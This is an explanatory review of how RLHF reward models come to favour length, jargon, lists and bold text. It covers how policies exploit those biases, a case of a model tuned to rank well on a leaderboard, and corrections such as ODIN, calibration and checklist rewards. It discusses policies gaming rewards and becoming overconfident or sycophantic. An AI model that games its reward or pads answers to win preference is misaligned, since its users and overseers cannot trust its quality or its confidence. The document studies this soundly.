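Developers can also tune a model to these preferences. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the site (The Verge, *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in The Decoder, 2025). In the more than 2,000 contests that LMArena released, the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', and often included emoticons. With the correction for style, the model fell to fifth place. Style therefore explains part of its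 rank, though the model still beat most of its competitors on whatever the correction didn't account for.

### Where the reward models learned it

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 of the answer pairs used to train their reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

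The reward models chose the answer with jargon in 47.5% of the test pairs, so their preference for it hardly exaggerates the training data. But in ordinary answers, jargon often comes with knowledge of the subject. Once the rewriting had separated the two, people no longer preferred the technical answer, while most of the reward models' preference remained.

A reward model can learn such a preference from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing lists from a training set, and a reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time, showing almost no preference. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same text without one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model chose lists in 71.5% of test pairs. At 0.7%, it chose them in 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% of such pairs raised the rate at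 which the model chose bold from 57.5% to 88%. Ordinary preference data is seldom so consistent, but the result fits Singhal and colleagues' finding that a minority of easy pairs can teach a reward model to favour length.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies against a reward model that favoured both bold text and lists, and the policies exploited these preferences. PPO and a form of DPO that samples new answers between rounds produced more bold text and lists than ordinary DPO did.

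Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, asked which parts of the training data a reward model learns as general rules and which it merely memorises. They trained the same small reward model, based on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on 25 overlapping samples of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the samples and missing from five. For each pair they calculated

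memorisation = average P(correct choice) when the pair was in training − average P(correct choice) when it was not

Suppose the reward models give the right answer a probability of 0.9 when trained on a pair and 0.3 when not. Memorisation is the difference, 0.6, which means the models learned this pair individually, since the rest of the data would not have led them to the correct choice.

The reward models preferred long, complex answers in pairs they hadn't seen. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the reward models usually had to memorise the pair to rank it correctly. In PRISM, one of the two datasets, the most heavily memorised group of pairs included some in which people had preferred a one-word answer.

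This helps explain why a reward model can look accurate on data like its training set and still reward padding. A policy in training keeps writing new answers, and the reward model has no memorised exceptions for them, so it applies the general rule that longer is better.

Verhoeven and colleagues found other shortcuts unrelated to quality. PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to recognise their styles and favour the popular ones. In the second dataset, Community, the same language model wrote all the answers to a given prompt, so style helped less. The reward models there memorised the preferences of people recruited in a second wave. Much of their memorisation was also of pairs with an obvious winner, where it was least useful.

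The method finds associations but can't prove what caused a score. Each pair was missing from only five training runs, so the estimates for individual pairs are noisy. A smaller experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions. Fein and colleagues found a related sensitivity to style. All five reward models they studied tended to score text higher when it resembled the writing of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

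### Repairing reward models with new pairs

If a few hundred well-chosen pairs can create a bias, a similar number might remove one. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They left the preferred answer unchanged. To correct for length, for example, they paired a good answer with a lengthened version of a worse one. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained each reward model further on them.

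Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Nearly all the improvement in miscalibration came from two features.

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
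| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The length result is disappointing. The reward models chose the longer answer about 15 percentage points less often but agreed with people only 3.4 points more often, which could be chance. If every change was from the long answer to the short one, about nine of those 15 points were corrections and about six were new errors. The new pairs probably contributed to this, because the lengthened answer lost in every pair. Such pairs could teach a reward model to penalize length in general, and they included no examples where the extra words made an answer better.

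Structure and flattery needed less correction because the reward models already chose them no more often than people did. Making the models choose them even less often seems to have slightly reduced agreement, though that could also be due to chance.

A combined repair for length, jargon and vagueness lowered the rate of choosing the longer answer to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. It also lowered scores by about 0.9% on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models pick the better answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a language model against any of the repaired reward models, so it's unknown how much the repairs would reduce padding in a model's answers.

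Fixing some biases can also leave others in place or make them worse. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### When the longer answer loses

The four reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment favoured longer answers to everyday questions. Fein and colleagues found the opposite in newer models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For each problem, they collected a correct and an incorrect solution from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had the same model rewrite each correct solution with more explanation and context, which raised the average to 477 words. The table shows the share of problems on which each reward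 model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution at normal length | Correct solution, lengthened |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones at normal length and chose the longer text. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was wordy. The Allen Institute's model chose a wrong but shorter solution on 44% of problems. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

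So reward models don't always favour length, but the newer ones don't simply prefer short answers either. Among 64 ordinary solutions to the same problem, the correlation between length and reward was between −0.02 and +0.03 for the four newer models, compared with +0.30 for DeBERTa. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request, the correlation was positive for all of them, from 0.27 to 0.47. However, the RewardBench 2 correlations pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts may call for answers that are both longer and better.

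Length alone may not explain why the lengthened solutions scored lower. Only they had gone through a rewriter, so the rewriting itself could have affected their scores, a problem that rewriting twice is meant to solve. The paper describes a correctness check on the original solutions but mentions none on the rewrites, and a small model told to triple the length of a calculation could easily introduce a mistake. The reward models may also have been penalizing repetition, which would be reasonable if they didn't then rank a wrong solution higher.

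Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the length bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over lengthened solutions, subtracted the average over the normal ones, and scaled the result to a direction p of length one. Before the reward model computed a score from its activations h, they replaced h with

h − (p·h)p

which removes whatever part of h lies along that direction. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on lengthened solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss at normal length. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about what guessing would achieve, because it had been relying on length to choose.

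The correction made much less difference when the reward models had to pick the best of 64 ordinary solutions. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, while the four newer models changed by 0.2 points at most.

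## Taking length out of the reward

Fein and colleagues corrected finished reward models by removing one direction from their activations. Other corrections separate length from quality during the reward model's training, or subtract an estimated length bonus from its scores afterwards. Long answers often score well for good reasons, so all of these corrections can also remove reward that the answers deserve. The same problem spoiled most of the 2023 length penalties and balanced datasets.

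### A win rate with length held equal

Testing a correction takes a measure that doesn't itself favour long answers. The usual one is the length-controlled win rate, from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer and gives a probability that the first is better. The plain win rate is the average of those probabilities. Dubois and colleagues fitted them with

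P(model's answer wins) = σ(m + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + d)

where m is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how much length sways the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so a lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a lead of three as barely more than 0.99. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average what remains over the instructions. Asking one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed moved its plain win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The closer agreement with Arena mentioned earlier rests on only 38 models and could still be chance (p = 0.07).

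This correction, like Arena's style correction, can mistake quality for length. Arena's operators give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, avoid the formula by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. With either method, a language model still judges the answers, and its bias toward lists or flattery remains.

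### ODIN's two heads

A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, and a final layer, called a head, weights them to produce the score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). During training, the sum of the two has to account for people's choices:

ranking loss = −log σ([r_Q + r_L](preferred) − [r_Q + r_L](rejected))

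A second loss pushes the heads apart. With ρ for the correlation across a batch of answers,

length loss = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head follows length perfectly and the quality head doesn't follow it at all. A third loss penalises any overlap between the two heads' weights. After training, the researchers throw the length head away and train the policy on r_Q alone.

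They tried this on Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model, with about 22,000 human comparisons. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The results are less encouraging when the test pairs are split by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. The last row of the table follows from the first two, given that people preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

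| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Correct when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| Scored the longer answer higher | about 78% | about 73% |

Although ODIN's reward had almost no correlation with length, it still scored the longer answer higher in nearly three pairs out of four, and it was wrong more often than right when people preferred the shorter one. The correlation is measured across answers to many different prompts, while each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, so removing the correlation doesn't guarantee that length stops affecting the choice within a pair.

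Training with ODIN improved the policies. Chen and colleagues ran PPO and a simpler algorithm, ReMax, with many different settings, and used GPT-4 to compare policies whose answers were the same length. The policies trained with ODIN scored higher when answers were longer than 210 tokens. Subtracting a fixed amount per token from an ordinary reward also helped, but less. Eight college students preferred ODIN's answers to those from policies trained with this length penalty at each of three matched lengths. The students were told to consider brevity, but this should matter little because the average lengths were the same.

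### Subtracting the average score for each length

ODIN requires training a new reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct an existing one using nothing but a batch of answers it has already scored. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they fit a smooth curve through the scores, giving most weight to answers of nearly the same length, and subtract it:

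corrected lead = [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] − [c(length of y₁) − c(length of y₂)]

Here c is the height of the curve. In the invented example from earlier, the padded 400-word answer B scored 4.2 and the 100-word answer A scored 3.4. If answers of about 100 words average 3.1 and answers of about 400 words average 4.3, the corrected scores are 0.3 for A and −0.1 for B. A now leads by 0.4, which equals its lead in quality.

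The example works because it assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If the 400-word answers in the batch really were better by 0.5, the curve would include that 0.5, and the correction would subtract it from every long answer, padded or not. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and offer a constant that lets users subtract only part of the curve.

Across 33 reward models, the correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points. The largest gain was 9.2 points and the largest loss was about one point. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Correcting 300,000 rewards took 30 seconds on one processor.

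The researchers also used corrected scores to train policies with DPO. For each of about 60,000 instructions, they took five answers from the starting model and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The table shows the results with FsfairX, the reward model mentioned earlier for its preference for bold text.

| Policy | Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Characters per answer | Average on eight benchmarks |
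|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none (starting model) | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| | original | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| | fixed length penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| | calibrated | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | none (starting model) | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| | original | 62.8% | 2,365 | 58.9 |
| | fixed length penalty | 67.5% | 1,491 | 60.5 |
| | calibrated | 69.5% | 1,798 | 60.8 |

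A penalty of 0.001 points per character achieved most of the improvement here, so the curve's main advantage may be convenience. Reward models use different scales, so a penalty that suits one can have no effect on another. With Eurus-RM-7B as the judge, the same penalty left sensitivity to requests for longer or shorter answers unchanged at 37.8%, while calibration cut it to 11.8%.

### Learning the shape of the bias

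Length can influence scores even when the correlation between them is zero. For example, if scores rise up to 100 tokens and fall just as steeply afterwards, the straight-line correlation can be zero. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a small second network, f, to learn how scores vary with length.

They start with an ordinary reward model and leave its length bias in place. Next, they train f, which receives only the answer's length, to make its output correlate as strongly as possible with the reward:

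fitting loss = −|ρ(r, f(length))|

Finally, they train the reward model to go on matching people's choices while becoming uncorrelated with f:

debiasing loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + |ρ(r, f(length))|

In this last stage, training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so that f can fit any dependence on length that remains or newly appears. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. A penalty proportional to length would have been roughly right for short answers but too large for long ones.

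Zhao and colleagues compared their method with ODIN on Anthropic's collection of human preferences. They had each reward model relabel 8,000 pairs, trained policies on the relabelled pairs with DPO, and measured length-controlled win rates.

| Reward model | Correct when people preferred the longer answer | Correct when people preferred the shorter answer | Win rate after DPO | Tokens per answer |
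|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 57.4% | 267 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 58.0% | 214 |
| Gemma 2 9B, bias fitting | 69.1% | 66.4% | 59.5% | 189 |

People preferred the longer answer in 58% of these pairs. Going by the table, the Qwen reward model with bias fitting came close to that rate, choosing the longer answer in about 57%, compared with 63% for ODIN and 65% for the ordinary model. ODIN chose longer answers too often even though its reward had almost no correlation with length. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Answers also clearly became shorter, but the win rates are less certain, since a difference of 1.5 points on 805 instructions could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues did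 not run PPO because of the compute it requires. They also doubt that the ideal correlation is zero, because people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

### Paying for length only where the question calls for it

That doubt is the starting point of Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want several paragraphs, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a sentence or two. Their reward model has a quality head q and a length head l, much like ODIN's, but keeps both. A third head, p, reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

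reward = q(prompt, answer) + p(prompt) × l(prompt, answer)

The method was the only one of three corrections that didn't reduce accuracy on WebGPT, the dataset where length accounted for nearly all the reward gain in Singhal and colleagues' study. The error columns show how often each reward model's choice differed from people's, first when people preferred the longer answer and then when they preferred the shorter one.

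| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, longer preferred | Errors, shorter preferred | Tokens after PPO | Wins and losses against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% and 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% and 28% |

The last column compares policies trained on each reward, with GPT-4o as the judge and ties left out. The adaptive method's policy beat the ordinary one with answers that were 13% shorter, so a judge's preference for length can't explain the win. Bu and colleagues didn't compare the adaptive policy directly with ODIN's, whose answers were even shorter.

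Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if people preferred the longer answer. That preference doesn't show that the question needed a long answer, since someone may have picked the longer one because it was correct, or after a quick glance. The prompt head learns from the same labels, so if people tend to reward padding on a certain kind of question, it will learn to reward padding there too. Where p is high, the length head rewards all tokens, whether or not they are useful. In a check on four Reddit forums, people's ratings depended on length more in some forums than in others, and the reward model's reliance on length followed these differences more closely than ODIN's did. Bu and colleagues also report that some combinations of model and data showed no length exploitation in preliminary experiments, so the method would have nothing to correct in those cases.

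### A penalty that made answers shorter and less accurate

Researchers evaluated all four methods mainly by length, accuracy on preference pairs and win rates. Lamparth and colleagues argue that these measures can miss an important failure, which they call reward bias substitution. Reward models have several biases at once, and when developers remove one, training may push the policy towards another.

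Their main evidence is the GRPO experiment mentioned earlier, which charged the policy for every token:

reward = R − λ × (tokens / 100)

R is the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. With λ = 8, an answer that is 50 tokens longer than another has to score more than four points higher to earn a higher reward. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on general prompts, using λ = 0, 4 and 8 and four random seeds for each value.

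They then tested it on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, where the model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
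| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were correct, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that the model's confidence was no better than chance at telling them apart.

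With λ = 8, all these measures except MMLU became clearly worse. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the policy hedging less. Earlier studies found that reward models score confident answers higher than hedged ones, and a length penalty further rewards dropping hedges. Training without the penalty didn't raise confidence, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the change.

The policy became more overconfident mostly because its accuracy fell and its confidence didn't fall with it. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Higher confidence accounted for four of those 19 points, and lower accuracy for the other 15. Dropping hedges doesn't obviously explain why the policy answered fewer questions correctly.

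### Why a fixed test set can't detect this

Researchers test reward models on answers written in advance, where they can check whether scores still correlate with length and how often they match people's choices. But a policy in training writes new answers, and how its writing changes depends partly on which features already occur together in it.

A simplified case, like the one in Lamparth and colleagues' proof, makes this precise. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as length, confidence and usefulness, and that these are normally distributed across the starting policy's answers. If a correction removes a bonus of g points per unit of length, then at the optimum

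change in a feature's average = −g × cov(feature, length) / β

The covariance, cov, is positive if longer answers from the starting policy tend to have more of the feature and negative if they tend to have less. β is the strength of the KL penalty. Four starting policies can then respond to the same correction in four ways:

| Longer answers from the starting policy tend to be | Usefulness after the correction | Confidence after the correction | Outcome |
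|---|---|---|---|
| less useful, equally confident | rises | unchanged | success |
| less useful, less confident | rises | rises | success with a side effect |
| more useful, less confident | falls | rises | bias substitution |
| more useful, equally confident | falls | unchanged | overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same in every row, so any score computed from them is also the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such sets of four exist even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer. A larger or more varied test set doesn't help, because the missing information is about what the policy will write.

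Lamparth and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' calibration to five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 answers to a prompt. When answers to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a model chooses only among answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For three of the models, this within-prompt correlation changed from positive to negative.

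This can happen when scores rise steeply with length across prompts but only slightly among responses to the same prompt. If 100 extra words add one point across prompts but only 0.2 points within a prompt, subtracting a full point per 100 words leaves a 0.8-point penalty on the longer response to the same prompt. With the calibrated scores, length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected choices ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, and one model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' projection did better, with win rates above 51% for four of the five models, but 46.2% for the fifth.

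The researchers therefore want anyone who proposes a correction to optimise against it, using best-of-n or a short training run, and compare the result with what the uncorrected reward produces. The comparison should cover true quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also ask for results from at least two unrelated starting models, and for the spread of the rewards before and after the correction. Halving that spread leaves rankings the same but doubles the effect of the KL penalty.

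They prove that measuring quality and the other features is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. The result follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, and it covers only the features someone thought to measure. It also requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers lacked in the first place.

None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with this evidence. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though two of these drops appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. For another 12, the papers reported better policies but didn't measure the other features. For the remaining 13, the papers didn't measure the effect on a policy's quality at all. No paper in the survey checked whether the trained policy had become more confident. Most of these corrections may still work as intended, but they haven't been tested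 fully enough to show it.

### How far one small model supports the claim

The proof holds for any reward model, but it shows only that substitution is possible and that fixed tests can't rule it out. How often it happens has to be measured, and the GRPO experiment covers one policy of 3 billion parameters, one reward model, one set of training prompts and one type of penalty. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this. The interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 also runs from 29% to 52%, so the true drop could be small or very large.

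A bigger problem is that there was little length bias to remove. Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer. The λ = 4 penalty removed 16 tokens, which brought answers back to about their starting length, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, where answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. So the experiment shows more about forcing a model to be brief than about undoing the growth that training causes.

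The mechanism is uncertain too. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model in these runs gave higher scores to confident answers of equal length, and they didn't count refusals, which would also lower accuracy. They also didn't judge the quality of the policy's answers to general requests like those it trained on. Some of the 34 tokens that the stronger penalty removed may well have been padding.

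Other evidence makes the general idea plausible. The over-cautious refusals in Miao and colleagues' retest of the 2023 length penalty are another side effect of the same kind of correction. An independent audit of the same Skywork reward model found that it favoured fabricated quotations, invented supporting details and even triple spaces between words, so a policy has other biases to exploit. But the length penalty didn't detectably increase sycophancy in the GRPO runs. When a user objected, the model abandoned 58% of its correct answers without the penalty and 60% with the stronger one, a difference well within chance. The researchers had reason to expect an increase. In 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, which suggests that a length penalty might encourage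 sycophancy.

Some corrections have also improved results on tests other than length. In Huang and colleagues' DPO runs, training on the original reward lowered benchmark performance, and calibration recovered part of the loss. Li and colleagues' reduced reward for longer answers also beat ordinary training on Arena-Hard. Neither benchmark score measures unwarranted confidence, so these results don't rule out a shift towards it. Li and colleagues' set-up would make a better test of substitution than Lamparth and colleagues', because its answers had actually doubled in length and a correction had extra length to remove.

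## Training on checklists instead of a reward model

To correct a reward model, developers have to know which bias to look for, and removing one can leave others in place. Some have therefore replaced the single overall score with a checklist for each request. They have a language model grade the answer on every item, then combine the grades. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) presented this method at the NeurIPS conference as reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, or RLCF, in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Many papers call such a checklist a rubric.

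### Writing a checklist from failed answers

In RLCF, a checklist is a set of yes/no questions about a response, such as "Does the text contain 3 commas?" A response should be acceptable if and only if the answer to every question is yes, so the checklist has to cover everything that matters. Viswanathan and colleagues also want each question to deal with one thing and have an objective answer, because rewarding a bad response often does more damage in reinforcement learning than failing to reward a good one.

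RLCF bases each checklist on sample answers to a request, because a language model that sees only the request may write a list that does little more than repeat it. Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first answer the request, with varying success. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then reads the answers and lists the ways an answer could fail, each as a question with an importance weight from 0 to 100. The researchers did this for 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI models, and released the lists as a dataset called WildChecklists.

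One of the paper's sample requests is about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects the way someone commands a fire crew at an incident. The checklist has five items:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains how dyspraxia affects incident command | 100 |
| Has a logical flow of information | 90 |
| Covers multiple ways dyspraxia has an effect | 80 |
| Is free of irrelevant information | 75 |
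| Is concise | 75 |

The items about explaining the effect and covering several effects are presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something. The last two are absence criteria, which an answer meets by leaving something out.

The researchers compared the two ways of writing lists on InFoBench, a set of 500 requests with several requirements each. They graded the lists for 50 requests by hand and preferred the one written from sample answers 56% of the time and the simpler one 38%. They also rated the lists written from answers as more comprehensive, 82 against 74. GPT-4o graded the lists for all 500 requests and also preferred those written from answers, but rated them slightly less comprehensive, 65 against 69. So it isn't clear that starting from failures makes a list more complete. This method may also miss padding, because if none of the four small models pads its answer,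 the larger model has no example of padding to write an item about.

Models trained on lists written from answers followed every instruction in 72.6% of prompts on IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, compared with 69.5% for models trained on the simpler lists. The two groups scored the same on InFoBench.

### From item scores to preference pairs

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two answers to each request. The 72-billion-parameter model, now the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 on each checklist item. A single score is noisy, so the researchers sample 25 scores and take the mean.

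Language models are poor at some simple checks, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For items like this, a language model writes a short Python program to do the check. A pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0, and the researchers average the result with the judge's score. The instructions for writing programs allow code only for exact questions of syntax or format. They recommend leaving 95% of items to a human expert, but in practice the judge scores those items.

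The item scores then go into a weighted average:

checklist score = sum of (weight × item score) / sum of weights

Another of the paper's samples is a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. The two checklist items, each with a weight of 100, are whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. One answer was a jumble of several languages, which the program passed but the judge scored 0. If the program covered only the first item, that item gets 50, the average of the program's and judge's scores, and the second gets 0, so the overall score is 25. Without a checklist, the same judge gave both the jumble and a correct translation an overall score of 100.

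Finally, the researchers keep the 40% of pairs whose answers differ most on at least one item. They label the answer with the higher total score as preferred and train the policy on these pairs with DPO. A pair can therefore qualify because of one item and get its label from the others. This seems to make little difference, since in an appendix, selecting pairs by total score instead of by a single item gave nearly the same results when the researchers discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs. Performance dropped sharply only when they discarded 90%.

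Most of the computing time goes to grading, which took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, while DPO took about three hours. Using five scores per item instead of 25 reduced grading to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, but the gains on difficult requests became less consistent.

### Why a checklist should resist padding

*CARMO*, a 2024 paper on reward modelling, had already argued that criteria written for each request would prevent models from exploiting superficial features such as bullet lists. The argument is easiest to follow if each criterion is pass-or-fail and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

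Text that doesn't help to meet any item then adds nothing to the score. A reward model with a length bias, by contrast, would give a higher score to an answer that restated a point for the third time. Once an answer meets every item, its score is 1, and nothing the policy adds can increase it. The list can also include an item against irrelevant text, so that padding lowers the score.

In the earlier invented example, answer B is the good answer A plus 300 words of unrequested background. Suppose the checklist has four equally weighted items. Three are about content, and both answers meet them. The fourth requires that the answer contain no irrelevant text.

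| | Length-biased reward model | Three content items | With the fourth item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.4 | 3/3 = 1.0 | 4/4 = 1.0 |
| Answer B | 4.2 | 3/3 = 1.0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

With three items, A and B tie. If GRPO draws a group of eight such answers, they all earn the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. Training on these groups doesn't encourage padding, but it doesn't correct a policy that already pads. With the fourth item, a group of six A's and two B's gives each A a rating of +0.58 and each B a rating of −1.73. The length-biased reward model produced the same ratings with the signs reversed.

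### What the argument assumes about the judge

Padding earns nothing only if the judge can tell that it meets no item. Suppose the judge is biased toward elaboration and gives A credit for its third content item only 80% of the time, while B always gets it. With three items, B wins by an average of 1.0 to 0.93. With the fourth item, which checks for the absence of irrelevant background, A averages 0.95 and beats B as long as the judge detects B's irrelevant background more than 20% of the time. An absence criterion can therefore make up for some bias in the rest of the list, provided the judge applies it.

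Exam grading gives some evidence that a judge with a scoring guide can grade without rewarding length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same models then graded all the answers. Luna's answers averaged about 230 characters and Sonnet's about 520, but their average marks were almost the same (0.868 and 0.875 out of 1). Within a single question, longer answers did score higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, which Lin attributes to their covering more of the criteria.

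The comparison isn't conclusive, because one model wrote all the short answers and the other wrote all the long ones. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse, a small bonus for length could have hidden the difference. Unlike a policy in training, the models also had no incentive to exploit the judges.

Lin also found that, on 12 of the questions, the judges agreed just as well when they had the official answer but no criteria. When they had neither, their agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.63 (1 means that the judges are interchangeable), and their marks rose by 0.074. RLCF's judge has no official answer, only the request, the policy's answer and the checklist item, so it is closer to the condition in which Lin's judges agreed less and marked more generously.

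Splitting one judgement into several has a cost as well. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, worked out when a checklist gives a more accurate training signal than a single pass/fail verdict. Averaging K item verdicts reduces noise, and if the errors are independent, the variance is at most 1/(4K). But an answer that fails one requirement still earns partial credit for the others. For an answer that should fail overall, they proved that the checklist's training update is at least as accurate as the single verdict's when

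(1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1) × Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

Here Δ is the share of items the answer meets, p′ is the chance that the judge accepts an item the answer meets, q′ is the chance that it rejects an item the answer doesn't meet, and q is the chance that a single overall verdict correctly rejects the answer.

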